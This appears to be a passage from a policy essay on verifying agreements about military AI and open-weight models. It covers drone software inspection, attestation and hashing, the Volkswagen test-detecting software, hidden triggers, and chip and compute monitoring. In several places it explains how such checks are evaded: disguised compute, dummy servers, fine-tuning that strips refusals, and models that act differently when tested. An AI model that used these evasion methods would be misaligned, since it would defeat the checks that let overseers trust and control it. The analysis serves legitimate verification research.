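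A developer can also let customers fine-tune a model on its own servers without giving them the weights. Thinking Machines sells such a service and argues that it provides most of the benefits of openness, while the company can still monitor customers and withdraw access. These controls work only as long as the weights stay on the servers.

Withholding the weights gives the developer the most control. Tse and colleagues would suspend a release if a model crossed one of their red lines. The promise is simple to state, and anyone can see if the developer breaks it openly, but a secret transfer or a theft is much harder to notice. Outsiders also can't examine the model themselves, so they have to trust the developer or negotiate access.

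### Copies that nobody can recall

The main objection to relying on any test before release is that a developer can't recall an open model if the test missed something. It can remove its own copy from the internet, but not the copies on other people's computers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, learned that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and went back to the previous one. It could not do the same with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues say people download more than 3 million times a month. Another open model, GLM-5.3, has had about 410,000 downloads in a month.

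The judgement made at release can also become wrong later, even if the file never changes. Rosati and colleagues downloaded the same *Deep Ignorance* weights that O'Brien and colleagues had published, and only the knowledge of how to train them had advanced. A matching hash would have confirmed that the file was the same, even though the estimate of how long it would resist further training was already out of date. Cheaper computers and better data can also make such estimates outdated, so a state or company that wants to rely on them needs to repeat them for years after the release, even though it can no longer withdraw the model.

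Supporters of open models reply that safeguards don't have to be unbreakable. Casper and colleagues accept that enough training on enough data can undo any safeguard, and think the practical aim is to make harmful changes sufficiently laborious. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, although highly motivated attackers remain a concern. Making the work harder stops some people who would have to do it themselves, but offers little protection once someone shares a model that has already been modified.

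The other part of the reply is that many weapons take more than a model's answers to build. A biological attack, for example, also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. Wallace and colleagues' results partly support this, since even their specially trained model could not match experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. However, they measured written answers, not whether the model helped anyone do laboratory work. *Guardrails Under Test* says that small amounts of advice and encouragement can add up over a long exchange. The argument from materials is much weaker for hacking, where the model can both produce the tool and operate it.

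It is also weaker for states, which have laboratories, engineers and money. Bondar found that Russian developers build applications for government and military use on foreign open-weight models, including Llama (American), Mistral (French), and Qwen and DeepSeek (Chinese). In its official strategy, Russia acknowledges that it has limited computing power and concentrates on applying models that others have developed, and open weights let it skip the most expensive part of the work.

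Bondar does not report that any of these adapted models gained a capability that an agreement would forbid, and developers can build an application on a model without retraining it. Her finding is evidence about who adapts open models. They may be a government's own engineers, using military data that the original developer has never seen. Meta could keep every promise it had made about Llama and still know nothing about their work. Only Russia could make a promise that covered that work, and evidence that it was keeping the promise would have to come from the computers and people it uses to adapt the models.

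## Inspecting a device and keeping its software as inspected

A computer is easier to check when it is inside a machine that an inspector can open. Suppose an army has promised to keep its drones remotely operated and hands one over for inspection. The drone is a quadcopter carrying a small bomb, a camera, a radio, and an onboard computer that can follow a target once an operator has marked it. The inspector has to find out whether anything except the operator's order can release the bomb, and whether that could change after the visit.

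### Tracing the order to fire

Reading all of the drone's software would take too long and would show the inspector more than most armies would accept. Mittelsteadt proposes opening only the parts that matter for the promise. Applied to the quadcopter, his procedure looks like this:

1. The army and the inspectors agree on a *verification zone* that the inspectors may examine in full. Here it contains the bomb release, the radio receiver and the link between them. Navigation, image recognition, battery management and the operating system stay closed, in *quarantine zones*.
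2. The inspector assumes that every closed zone contains AI, so the army doesn't have to reveal whether it does.
3. The inspector traces every wire and software connection through which an order could reach the release. The drone fails if a closed zone can send that order, and passes if only the receiver can.
4. If a closed zone has to send the release other data, the inspector examines the *checkpoint*, a small program that all messages into the open zone must pass through. It might accept a target's coordinates from the navigation computer but reject an order to fire from the same source.
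5. The inspector looks for AI chips in the open zone.

With this procedure, the inspector does not have to do the hardest task, which is understanding a trained model that even its developers can barely interpret. The procedure allows image recognition that can identify a tank by itself, as long as it cannot drop the bomb. Mittelsteadt expects a checkpoint's code to be short and simple enough for an inspector to follow.

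He accepts that few existing weapons would pass. Their parts are often too interconnected to divide into zones, and sending every order through one checkpoint could slow them down. Opening part of a weapon to outsiders also makes it more vulnerable to cyberattack. He therefore expects states to introduce zones gradually as they design new systems. Having to wait for new designs is less of an obstacle for small drones, whose makers change their designs often, than for aircraft that stay in service for decades.

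The operating system is a bigger problem than Mittelsteadt suggests. He would leave it closed to inspectors because states guard its details. But an operating system controls every program on its computer, so it could change the checkpoint or send the order itself. Separation by software is convincing only if the checkpoint runs on its own chip and that chip has the only wire to the release. An inspector could confirm this by looking at the circuit.

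The inspector also has to trace the order back beyond the drone. A radio message shows only that the order came from outside the drone, and a program at the ground station, rather than the operator, could have sent it. The open zone would have to extend to the button on the operator's console.

Most first-person-view drones have no bomb release, because they attack by flying into the target. The onboard computer may lawfully steer during lock-on, so a checkpoint can't block its steering commands. The checkpoint could instead control the circuit that arms the warhead, and accept the order to arm only from the operator who marks the target. That would show that a human authorised an attack, but not that the computer kept to the same target after the radio link broke.

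### What a chip shows

Armies that refuse to show any code could let inspectors examine only the hardware. AI programs do many simple calculations at once, and specialised chips speed this up with parallel circuits, less precise numbers and memory close to the processor. If the part that controls the weapon has no such chip, and no connection to a part that might have one, AI probably does not control the weapon. Mittelsteadt recommends this as a first check to decide which weapons need closer inspection.

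In 2021 he relied on a forecast by the consulting firm McKinsey that specialised chips would make up 70 percent of the chips in AI systems within five years. He also warned that ordinary processors can also run AI programs, though more slowly, and may be enough for small drones. Judging by what The Fourth Law says about its recognition software, the warning has proved more accurate than the forecast for small drones.

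Finding a computer on a drone is also poor evidence of a violation, because lawful lock-on needs one too. The inspection is more useful for estimating conversion time, which is much longer for a fleet without suitable computers. If an inspector finds no computers in a sample of drones, that finding will still largely hold a week later.

### Records of the installed software

The inspector can compute a hash of the software before leaving and compare it with a new one at the next visit to check whether anyone has changed the software. Mittelsteadt would hash either the open zone or, for wider coverage, the whole system.

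The hash has to include settings and model weights as well as programs. If autonomy is only a setting, a technician could switch it on without changing the program files. UN Regulation 156 (2021), which governs software updates in road and farm vehicles, already treats a change to configuration parameters as part of an update.

An inspector can't rely on a hash that the drone calculates itself, because a drone with altered software could keep a clean copy of the old version and hash that instead. Gambling regulators face the same danger, since a casino or an employee could profit from changing a slot machine's odds, so regulators use separate equipment to calculate the hash. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Hash Verifier* hashes a copy of a game's software and checks it against a list of software the state has approved, which the board tries to update every week.

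Ontario combines internal and external checks. Under *Part E*, the rules of the province's gambling regulator, AGCO, a machine's software might compare its own hashes with a protected master list. If the check fails, the software must stop safely and notify the operator, and the result goes into an unalterable report that the regulator can read. A central system must also start an independent check of the players' terminals. Missouri requires an on-demand check that takes no more than 20 minutes, through a port that inspectors can reach without opening the machine's logic compartment (*Mo. Code Regs. tit. 11 § 45-5.192*).

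Both regulators mention SHA-1, an old hash function. In 2017 researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A state planning to cheat could use the same method, because it could write the harmless and the forbidden version together before the first inspection. Nobody has produced such a pair for SHA-256, which Mittelsteadt's example uses. Missouri adds a key to the calculation, which also helps if the inspector chooses the key on the spot, because the hashes of the two prepared files would then no longer match.

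Mittelsteadt suggests that a device attached to the drone could hash its software at intervals between visits and broadcast the result. Such a device is still theoretical, and it would need its own connection to the drone's memory, because otherwise it would depend on the software it is meant to check. An army would want to switch it off near the front, since any radio signal can give away a drone's position.

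Hashing the software repeatedly limits how long a change can go unnoticed. But drones get new software so often that mismatches would be routine unless somebody had checked each new version beforehand.

### Listening to the processor

Electronic circuits give off weak radio waves that vary with the instructions they carry out. Mittelsteadt proposes attaching a sensor to an inspected drone. The sensor would learn the drone's normal signal patterns and raise an alarm when it picked up an unfamiliar one. The signals are too garbled to show what a complex system is doing. He counts this as an advantage because the sensor could detect a change without revealing the code.

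He cites research for the US defence research agency DARPA in which a similar method detected more than 99 percent of malicious programs inserted into a system. That is encouraging, but drones are a harder case because their circuits age and they fly past power lines, radars and jammers, all of which change the signals. The detection rate also doesn't account for false alarms. If each drone's sensor raised one false alarm every thousand days, a fleet of 50,000 drones would produce 50 a day.

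A more serious limit is that a stored program gives off no signal until it runs, so the sensor could reveal an autonomous mode in flight but not one stored in memory. It might also miss a retrained model, because a neural network does much the same sequence of calculations whatever its weights are. An inspector would have to trust both the sensor and the people who recorded its baseline, since a forbidden program that ran during the recording would count as normal.

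### Secure boot and remote attestation

Phones and computers already have two mechanisms for controlling and reporting what they run. With *secure boot*, a small program that the manufacturer built permanently into a chip runs first whenever the device is switched on. It checks the next program's digital signature and starts that program only if the signature is valid. That program checks the one after it, and so on until the whole system is running.

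Secure boot stops an enemy from loading new software onto a captured drone, but whoever holds the signing key can still approve any program. For a military drone, the army or its supplier usually holds that key, so an outsider can't use secure boot alone to check whether they are keeping their promise.

*Remote attestation* produces a signed report from a protected chip that states which software the device has loaded. At each start the chip sets a register to zero. Before a program runs, the chip combines its hash with the number already in the register:

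new value = hash(old value + hash of the program)

The plus sign means the chip joins the two codes end to end before hashing them. Software can add to the register this way but can't set it to a value of its choice. The final value therefore depends on every program the device measured and on their order. To request a report, the inspector sends a random number. The chip signs that number and the register's value with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old report.

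If the value matches the approved software, the inspector knows that a genuine chip recorded those programs at the last start. This is much better evidence than a hash from the drone's main computer, but it has several gaps:

- The report covers only what the device measures. If it doesn't measure the settings or the model's weights, someone can change them unnoticed.
- An attacker can exploit a flaw in an approved program after it has started, without changing the register.
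- The chip doesn't know which machine it is in. An army could leave the inspected computer on a shelf, answering every request correctly, and fly the drone with another one.

The inspector also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which certifies the keys. A state that makes its own chips could keep copies of the keys, and few armies would put a rival's chip in their weapons. The owner can also attack the chip physically. In 2010 the security researcher Christopher Tarnovsky showed that he could extract the secrets of a widely used protected chip after months of laboratory work. A government that owns the drone has far better laboratories.

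### Updates that need a second signature

Secure boot becomes useful for verification if the drone accepts only updates signed by both the manufacturer and an outsider, such as a treaty body. The owner could not then change the software alone. But the outsider's signature is useful only if the outsider reviews the update carefully. Engineers write *source code* that people can read, but the drone runs a machine-readable version. A careful reviewer would have to produce that version independently from the source code and confirm that its hash matches the update's.

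Nevada shows that such a system can work for a large number of machines. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* (2026) treats any change to a slot machine's "control program" as a modification that needs approval. The term covers software that helps determine wins and losses, including the random number generator. It excludes graphics and sound unless players need them to understand the game. This definition is close to Mittelsteadt's division into zones, except that it includes operating systems designed for gaming devices. The board also requires anyone who writes control programs to have a licence or work as a contractor under its rules, and it can revoke the approval of a game that contains an unsuitable contractor's code.

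The machines make it harder to bypass the approval. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) require a lockable cover over the circuit boards that contain the control programs. The machine must stop if someone removes the storage that holds these programs, and it may not connect directly to the internet. If a casino's central system sends out new programs, it must log each remote access and list the programs changed. It must also keep a new program separate from the running ones and authenticate it before unpacking or installing it.

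These rules depend on a regulator that can enter any casino and withdraw its licence, and no treaty body has that power over an army. Even with such a regulator, the reviewers can cheat. In the early 1990s Ronald Harris, a programmer who tested games for the Nevada board, rigged slot machines to pay out when a player inserted coins in a particular sequence.

Road vehicles are a closer match for drones, because they move around and receive updates by radio. UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to keep a register of software versions and their hashes, and to record the purpose of each update and the systems it may affect. Manufacturers must also assess whether an update will "add, alter or enable any functions" that were absent or switched off when the authorities approved the vehicle. The word "enable" covers dormant capability, where an update only switches on a program already stored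 in the vehicle.

Inspectors can read an identification number for the approved software through the vehicle's standard diagnostic port. Manufacturers must protect this number against tampering and change it when a modification requires a new or extended approval. Manufacturers can also disclose trade secrets to the authorities in confidence. These rules are useful models for a treaty, but because the number is a label, it is weaker evidence than a hash calculated from the software.

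The regulation also leaves much of the judgement to the manufacturer. According to VCA's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide by Britain's vehicle approval authority, assessors audit the manufacturer's management system and interview its staff. The authorities test a sample vehicle, and a certificate for the management system lasts up to three years. But the manufacturer decides in the first instance whether an update affects anything that needed approval. A state would be making the same judgement about its own weapons, and would have a much stronger reason to claim wrongly that an update had no such effect.

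An army would have good reasons to refuse a second signature. If a rival found a new way to jam its drones, the army would need an update within days, and the treaty body might take weeks or leak the details. Dividing the device into zones could reduce the delay. If the checkpoint has a separate chip, only updates to that chip need the second signature, and the army can change its navigation software as often as it likes. But the treaty body could no longer claim to know what the closed software can do. The army could store a complete autonomous targeting program there, and the inspection would prove only that the program couldn't release the bomb.

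### Two buses inside a mountain

The Norwegian public transport operator Ruter has tested whether outsiders could change the software in vehicles it already owned. In August 2025 it examined a new electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. It tested the buses inside a mountain, where it could isolate them from outside signals.

Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the VDL bus could not receive updates wirelessly. Yutong could access its bus for updates and diagnostics through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. This connection gave access to the control system for the battery and power supply, so in theory Yutong could stop the bus. The cameras on the buses had no internet connection.

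Yutong rejected the conclusion. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* quotes the company as calling remote control "technically impossible". Yutong also said that updates needed the operator's approval and affected only comfort, the interface and diagnostics. Ruter's test is better evidence of what the connection could reach, because Ruter examined an actual bus. However, Ruter did not say that Yutong had ever misused the access.

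The bus was easy to isolate because its systems were not very interconnected and it had only one link to the outside. Bus-News' *Ruter examines cybersecurity risks in Chinese electric buses* reports that removing the SIM card disconnects the bus immediately. Ruter can also delay incoming signals and examine an update before it reaches the bus. Ruter wants to introduce such protection before the next generation of buses, whose systems will be more interconnected and harder to secure. That supports Mittelsteadt's case for designing checkpoints into new systems early.

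Ruter owns the buses and wants to keep the manufacturer out. An arms inspector instead suspects the owner, who can install an update by cable where nobody is watching. A delay on the radio link would help an army check its foreign supplier, but it wouldn't help an inspector check the army, which could bypass it. An inspector who sees an update also may not understand it, particularly if the manufacturer has encrypted the file.

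### Software that recognises a test

All of these measures compare a device with an approved version, so they fail if the approved version was deceptive from the start. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with deceptive software for years. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the software detected official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The cars fully controlled their emissions during a test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

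A hash check would have found nothing wrong, because the cars ran the software Volkswagen had installed. The discovery began when researchers at West Virginia University drove cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory.

In its 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that employees had used the angle of the steering wheel to improve the software's ability to recognize tests. They had installed this change in existing cars through software updates that they presented as improvements. A regulator that relied on the manufacturer's description to approve updates would have approved these.

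Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares military AI to malware that stays inactive in a test environment and activates only when it reaches a real target. A drone's software could similarly check for signs of combat, such as a live warhead or a position near the front. Inspectors could vary these conditions to make the test more like real use, for example by taking a drone from a store at random and flying it at a range that the army had not chosen.

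Varied tests can catch a crude trigger, but not a secret code. Suppose the drone's autonomous mode starts only after it receives one particular 64-bit number. There are about 18 billion billion possible numbers, so an inspector trying a million per second would need more than half a million years to try them all. Mittelsteadt's zones are stronger than any test here because, if only the operator's console can trigger the release, the inspector doesn't need to know what the closed software would do after receiving the code. The open zone still has to be simple enough for someone to read every line and check every part.

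### An approved and an unapproved update

Suppose an army has declared 1,000 of the bomb-carrying quadcopters. Each has a separate checkpoint chip with secure boot and remote attestation, numbered seals on its case, and an emissions sensor. The treaty body has approved version 8 of the checkpoint's software.

Version 9 fixes a fault that sometimes makes the checkpoint reject a genuine order. The army submits the source code, and the treaty body confirms that the operator's console is still the only source of release orders the software accepts. The treaty body then signs the new version and adds its hash to the register. Meanwhile, a technician prepares another version that also accepts orders from the image recognition program. The technician could install it on the inspected chip or replace the chip with an uninspected one.

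| Check | Approved version 9 | Unapproved version on the inspected chip | Unapproved version on a replacement chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | The chip starts normally | The chip refuses to start, because the second signature is missing | The chip starts, because it doesn't require the signature |
| Remote attestation | The value expected for version 9 | No report, or an unknown value if the technician has disabled secure boot | The expected value, sent by the old chip from a shelf |
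| Hash at the next visit | A match | A mismatch, unless the technician has reinstalled version 9 | A match, if the technician has put the old chip back |
| Emissions sensor | A new pattern, which the announced update explains | A new pattern without an announced update | A new pattern, if the sensor is still on the drone |
| Seals and serial numbers | Intact | Probably intact | A broken seal or a wrong number, unless the technician has forged them |

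The digital checks work well against someone who changes the software on an inspected chip, and they give early warning if the army tries to convert many drones this way. The 200 technicians who could update 50,000 drones in a little over five days would finish about 9,600 on the first day, so a daily attestation report could expose them when they had converted about a fifth of the fleet.

A missing report is harder to interpret, because a drone in storage has no power and one at the front may be out of contact or destroyed. The inspector could demand to see the drone, but armies use up small drones so quickly that many will no longer exist. An army could also report a drone as lost and convert it.

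The inspector has to rely on seals, serial numbers and surprise visits to guard against a replacement chip. None of the checks can find a drone that the army never declared. A treaty would need rules for counting drones from the factory to their destruction, and intelligence about undeclared factories. Small drones are especially hard to count because soldiers can build them from commercial parts.

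### Computers that run new software every day

The approach suits machines that do one job with software that changes occasionally. A military cyber unit's computers run new programs every day, many of them written for a single task. A list of approved hashes would either stop that work or leave out most of what the unit runs. If a general AI model writes these programs, the list might contain only the model and ordinary programming software.

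For an open-weight model, a hash can confirm that the developer published the same weights that independent testers examined. This would expose a developer who had a weaker model tested and then released a stronger one, but it doesn't stop other people from training the published weights further.

A company that offers a model from its own servers could use remote attestation to show which weights it has loaded. Customers or inspectors could then detect an unannounced replacement on the servers they check. The company could still run a retrained copy on an undeclared server, so an inspector would also need to know what the company's other computers were doing.

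## Monitoring the computers that change a model

An inspector has to know where a company's other computers are before finding out what they are doing. Most proposals for international agreements on AI therefore start with the specialised chips that train and run large models. Anyone can copy a model's weights in minutes, but the chips are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from a few factories. The proposals usually limit *compute*, the amount of calculation that goes into a model. Developers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

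*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) divides verification into three tasks: locating AI chips (most commonly graphics processing units, or GPUs), checking that known chips are not carrying out a forbidden training run, and confirming that tests of a model are genuine. It assumes that the cheater is a state with billions of dollars to spend on evading the checks. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the measures in eight proposals and examines how small a facility can get before each kind of measure stops working.

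### Locating the chips

An agreement would probably begin with each state declaring its AI data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors would check a random sample of serial numbers, and cameras and controls at the entrances would show whether chips left later. Scher and Thiergart think states willing to admit the inspectors could have the lists and counts ready in less than a year, and joint monitoring of the entrances in less than two. New chips are easier to follow than existing ones, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced types.

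Counting serial numbers can fail to reveal that chips are missing. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers allegedly stood in for equipment that had already left, and one defendant allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works, and suggest ordering owners to send in particular chips within a day or two, for example to an American embassy.

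Chips could also help to prove their own location. A trusted server sends the chip a message that only the chip's secret key can answer, and measures the delay. Because no signal travels faster than light,

distance ≤ speed of light × delay ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, since a congested network also causes delay. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is developing software based on this principle. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill that would require location checks on exported chips. The method fails if someone extracts the key, and it cannot locate chips that are switched off.

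Undeclared chips are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of them to an owner but has located only about 15 percent of the total in specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

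Analysts can recognise a large data centre in satellite images by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection gets much harder below 10,000 chips. They acknowledge that this figure is based on a single analysis of public images, and that intelligence services may do better. But the figure also assumes that nobody is hiding the site, and they cannot rule out that a state could hide facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

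Their analysis covers only AI accelerators, the chips built for data centres. They exclude consumer GPUs, such as those in gaming computers, and leave open whether these could be used to break an agreement. Scher and Thiergart would also exempt most consumer chips, to avoid burdening people who are unlikely to pose a risk. Exempting these chips is reasonable for an agreement about the largest models, but much less so for one about fine-tuning.

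### Checking what known chips are doing

Once inspectors know how many chips a data centre has, they can calculate how much work it could do. In *compute accounting*, the operator shows that lawful work used up so much of this capacity that too little was left for a forbidden training run:

1. The operator keeps a register of every job, with the code, the data and regular copies of the weights.
2. Inspectors repeat small parts of some jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, and check that the results match.
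3. They classify other jobs by signs such as power use and network traffic.
4. They subtract the verified chip-hours from the total.

Scher and Thiergart call the shared data centre "a tall order", because it would handle some of a government's most sensitive code. The subtraction is also imprecise. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10²⁵ FLOP may take 1.5 × 10²⁵. An operator could falsely attribute undeclared work to these repeated calculations.

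Power use and network traffic reveal less about code, but a cheater can fake them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative data centres. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on training that was deliberately disguised.

Scher and Thiergart see more promise in limiting the connections between chips. Inspectors would divide a data centre's chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links between them. A large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange updates constantly, whereas a group that only answers users' questions mostly sends out text. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code. This measure could be ready within a year, but new training methods may defeat it. Ansari reports that start-ups have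 already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic in and out of a group of AI computers as raw evidence for later checks. The proposal explicitly does not cover undeclared computers.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about declared facilities than about hidden ones. They argue that inspectors can watch each chip and have the power cut off if doubts remain. Cutting the power would prevent a violation, but it would also stop all lawful work in the building, so states would probably accept it only in an emergency.

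### Controls on the chips themselves

Some researchers want to build the inspector's rules into the hardware. One design, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), places a small secure processor beside the AI chip and seals both in an enclosure. Opening the enclosure destroys the chip. The secure processor could count operations, save copies of the chip's memory for comparison with the register, or control which other chips it communicates with. An international authority could change these rules.

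Another option is a licence that expires. Without regular approval, the chip stops or slows to a small fraction of its normal speed. Ansari notes that many states may find this power to disable chips remotely politically unacceptable, since whoever holds it could use it in an unrelated dispute. Sharing the decision among several governments might help, but nobody has worked out the details.

None of this exists in a form that could withstand tampering by a state. The H100 already counts its own operations, but the counters are meant for finding faults, and software can interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop reliable controls, and another four years before enough chips have them. Scher and Thiergart think a separate processor added to existing chips could be ready sooner, after one or two years of development and a year of production and installation.

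The most useful rule for fine-tuning would be a list of permitted programs. A chip that runs only approved code on approved weights would block even a very small training job, as well as any model that someone had changed elsewhere. But such a list would make ordinary research very slow, and it would not apply to older chips and consumer GPUs.

### Proving how a developer trained and tested a model

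An inspector could ask for proof that a declared training run produced a particular model, rather than watch the chips. The simplest method is a spot check. *SciCheck* (2026), designed to expose fabricated research results, divides a run into segments. The researcher records the weights at the start and end of each segment and commits to the record with hashes. After that, a random draw determines which segments the checker will repeat.

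If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the checker repeats *k* of them, the chance of missing every false one is about (1 − *f*)ᵏ. If 100 of 1,000 segments are false, repeating 20 has an 88 percent chance of exposing the fraud. If one is false, the chance of finding it is 2 percent. Spot checks are therefore likely to expose an invented run but unlikely to find a single place where someone swapped in other weights.

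In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a fingerprint of the weights at every update, which takes little compute, and repeat a random sample of the updates. They tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and it slowed training by at most 19 percent in a test on a model with about 2 billion. The record can also show whether a particular text was in the training data, which would help to check a promise to filter out dangerous texts. But this check looks for the text itself, so a reworded version would probably pass.

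In the practical version, a disguised program on the trainer's own computer makes the record. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge or alter this program. This assumption may be adequate for a research competition, but it is a weak basis for checking a state that owns the computers.

A *zero-knowledge proof* does not need that assumption. It shows mathematically that a calculation followed the stated steps, without revealing the weights or data. The proof is quick to check but slow to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving 10,000 steps one after another would take two to four weeks. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a faster system, which takes about 17 seconds per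 step in its less computationally demanding setting and produces a final proof that a laptop can check in under a fifth of a second. According to Xia and colleagues, however, that paper does not state the size of its model.

A different kind of proof covers tests instead of training. With *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer commits to a set of weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer can't prepare the model for them. The developer then proves how well the model did on those texts without revealing the weights. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the main calculations take 131 seconds to prove.

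Scher and Thiergart propose authenticating tests with remote attestation from a protected area of the chip, which would compare the model's hash during the test with its hash in use. According to Ansari, the protection on current Nvidia chips doesn't extend across several chips, so it cannot cover the largest models. Even an authentic test may miss a capability, because evaluators do not always know how to get the best performance out of a model.

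The table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates of how feasible the main measures are and how long they would take to develop, counted from November 2024.

| Measure | Feasibility | Development time | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners | High | Under 1 year | Chips that nobody declares |
| Location by signal delay | High | 2–4 years | Stolen keys, chips that are switched off |
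| Slow links between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year | Training that needs little communication |
| Compute accounting | Medium | Under 1 year | Differences between declared and actual work |
| Repeating parts of declared jobs | Medium | 1–5 years | A data centre that both sides trust |
| FlexHEG | Medium | 2–5 years | Existing chips, hidden weaknesses in the design |
| Matching the tested model to the one in use | Medium | 1–4 years | Security against a state |

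Location checks have since developed faster than expected, and Avellar and Grunewald now think they could be in place within about a year. Progress on the other technical measures has been slower. In April 2026, Ansari still listed counting operations on the chip and proofs of training as needing research. Liu and Sharma's results improve on that, but only for small models and only if the trainer cannot tamper with the program that makes the record.

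These proofs can all show that a declared run took place and produced a given model, but none can show that the developer never trained another version on other computers.

### How little compute fine-tuning needs

A common rule of thumb for the compute of a training run is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six in the formula is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out how to change the weights. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only those parameters.

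Training an illustrative model with a trillion (10¹²) active parameters on another 300 million (3 × 10⁸) tokens would take 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens to teach their filtered models biology. At a realistic speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, one H100 would need about 1,250 hours, and a hundred would need 12.5 hours. The table repeats the calculation for two smaller models.

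| Active parameters | Compute | Time on one chip | Time on a hundred chips | Runs that add up to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1,250 hours | 12.5 hours | About 5,600 |
| 70 billion | 1.26 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 87.5 hours | 53 minutes | About 79,000 |
| 7 billion | 1.26 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 8.75 hours | 5 minutes | About 790,000 |

These figures measure the amount of work, not how long a real run would take. A single H100, with 80 gigabytes of memory, could not hold the largest model, whose weights fill 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Real runs are also less efficient than the formula assumes. O'Brien and colleagues' run, on models with 6.9 billion parameters, took about 34 chip-hours, roughly four times as long as the formula gives. But even if every time in the table were four times as long, a hundred chips could still retrain the largest model in about two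 days.

A hundred chips are also easy to miss. They fit in the container that satellites cannot distinguish from other equipment. In a declared data centre, they fit inside one of Scher and Thiergart's groups of 128, so slow links between groups would not hinder the work. A data centre with 10,000 chips could do the same work in seven and a half minutes. To notice the missing chip-hours, an inspector would have to account for the centre's work to within about half a percent of a day's capacity. Repeated calculations in a single run of 10²⁵ FLOP create a margin big enough to hide about 2,800 such jobs.

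Negotiators could lower the threshold to 10²¹ FLOP, which would catch the largest example, but one chip can do that much computation in 29 days. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor practically every AI chip in the world, and consumer GPUs as well to catch the retraining of smaller models. A gaming computer running at a tenth of an H100's speed could retrain the 7-billion-parameter model in less than four days.

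Koopmanschap and Barten found that only four of the eight proposals set compute thresholds, and only one gives a number for training after the initial phase. That proposal, a 2025 draft agreement, would ban such training above 10²³ FLOP, about 55 times the compute used in the largest example. It would also monitor any group of more than 16 H100s, but eight H100s, which fall below that threshold, could retrain the 70-billion-parameter model in 11 hours.

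Thoroughly teaching a model a difficult skill takes much more compute, because the team has to create data and try many approaches. In its worst-case test, OpenAI imagined an attacker with a compute budget in the millions of dollars. If an hour on one chip costs $2, a million dollars buys about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. A limit of 10²³ FLOP would cover that project, so monitoring might catch the most ambitious kinds of fine-tuning. It would still miss fine-tuning that removes refusals or teaches facts from an existing collection.

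### The European thresholds

The European Union's AI Act already uses a compute threshold, but to decide which companies have legal duties, not to verify a promise. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and must assess and reduce the risks. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) counts all the compute used in training and expects developers to estimate it before a large run begins. The Commission relies on developers' own figures, and Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check such figures.

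The Act treats people who modify someone else's model more leniently. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If they can neither find out nor estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields. The largest illustrative run uses about 1/1,850 of the higher threshold and 1/18 of the lower one.

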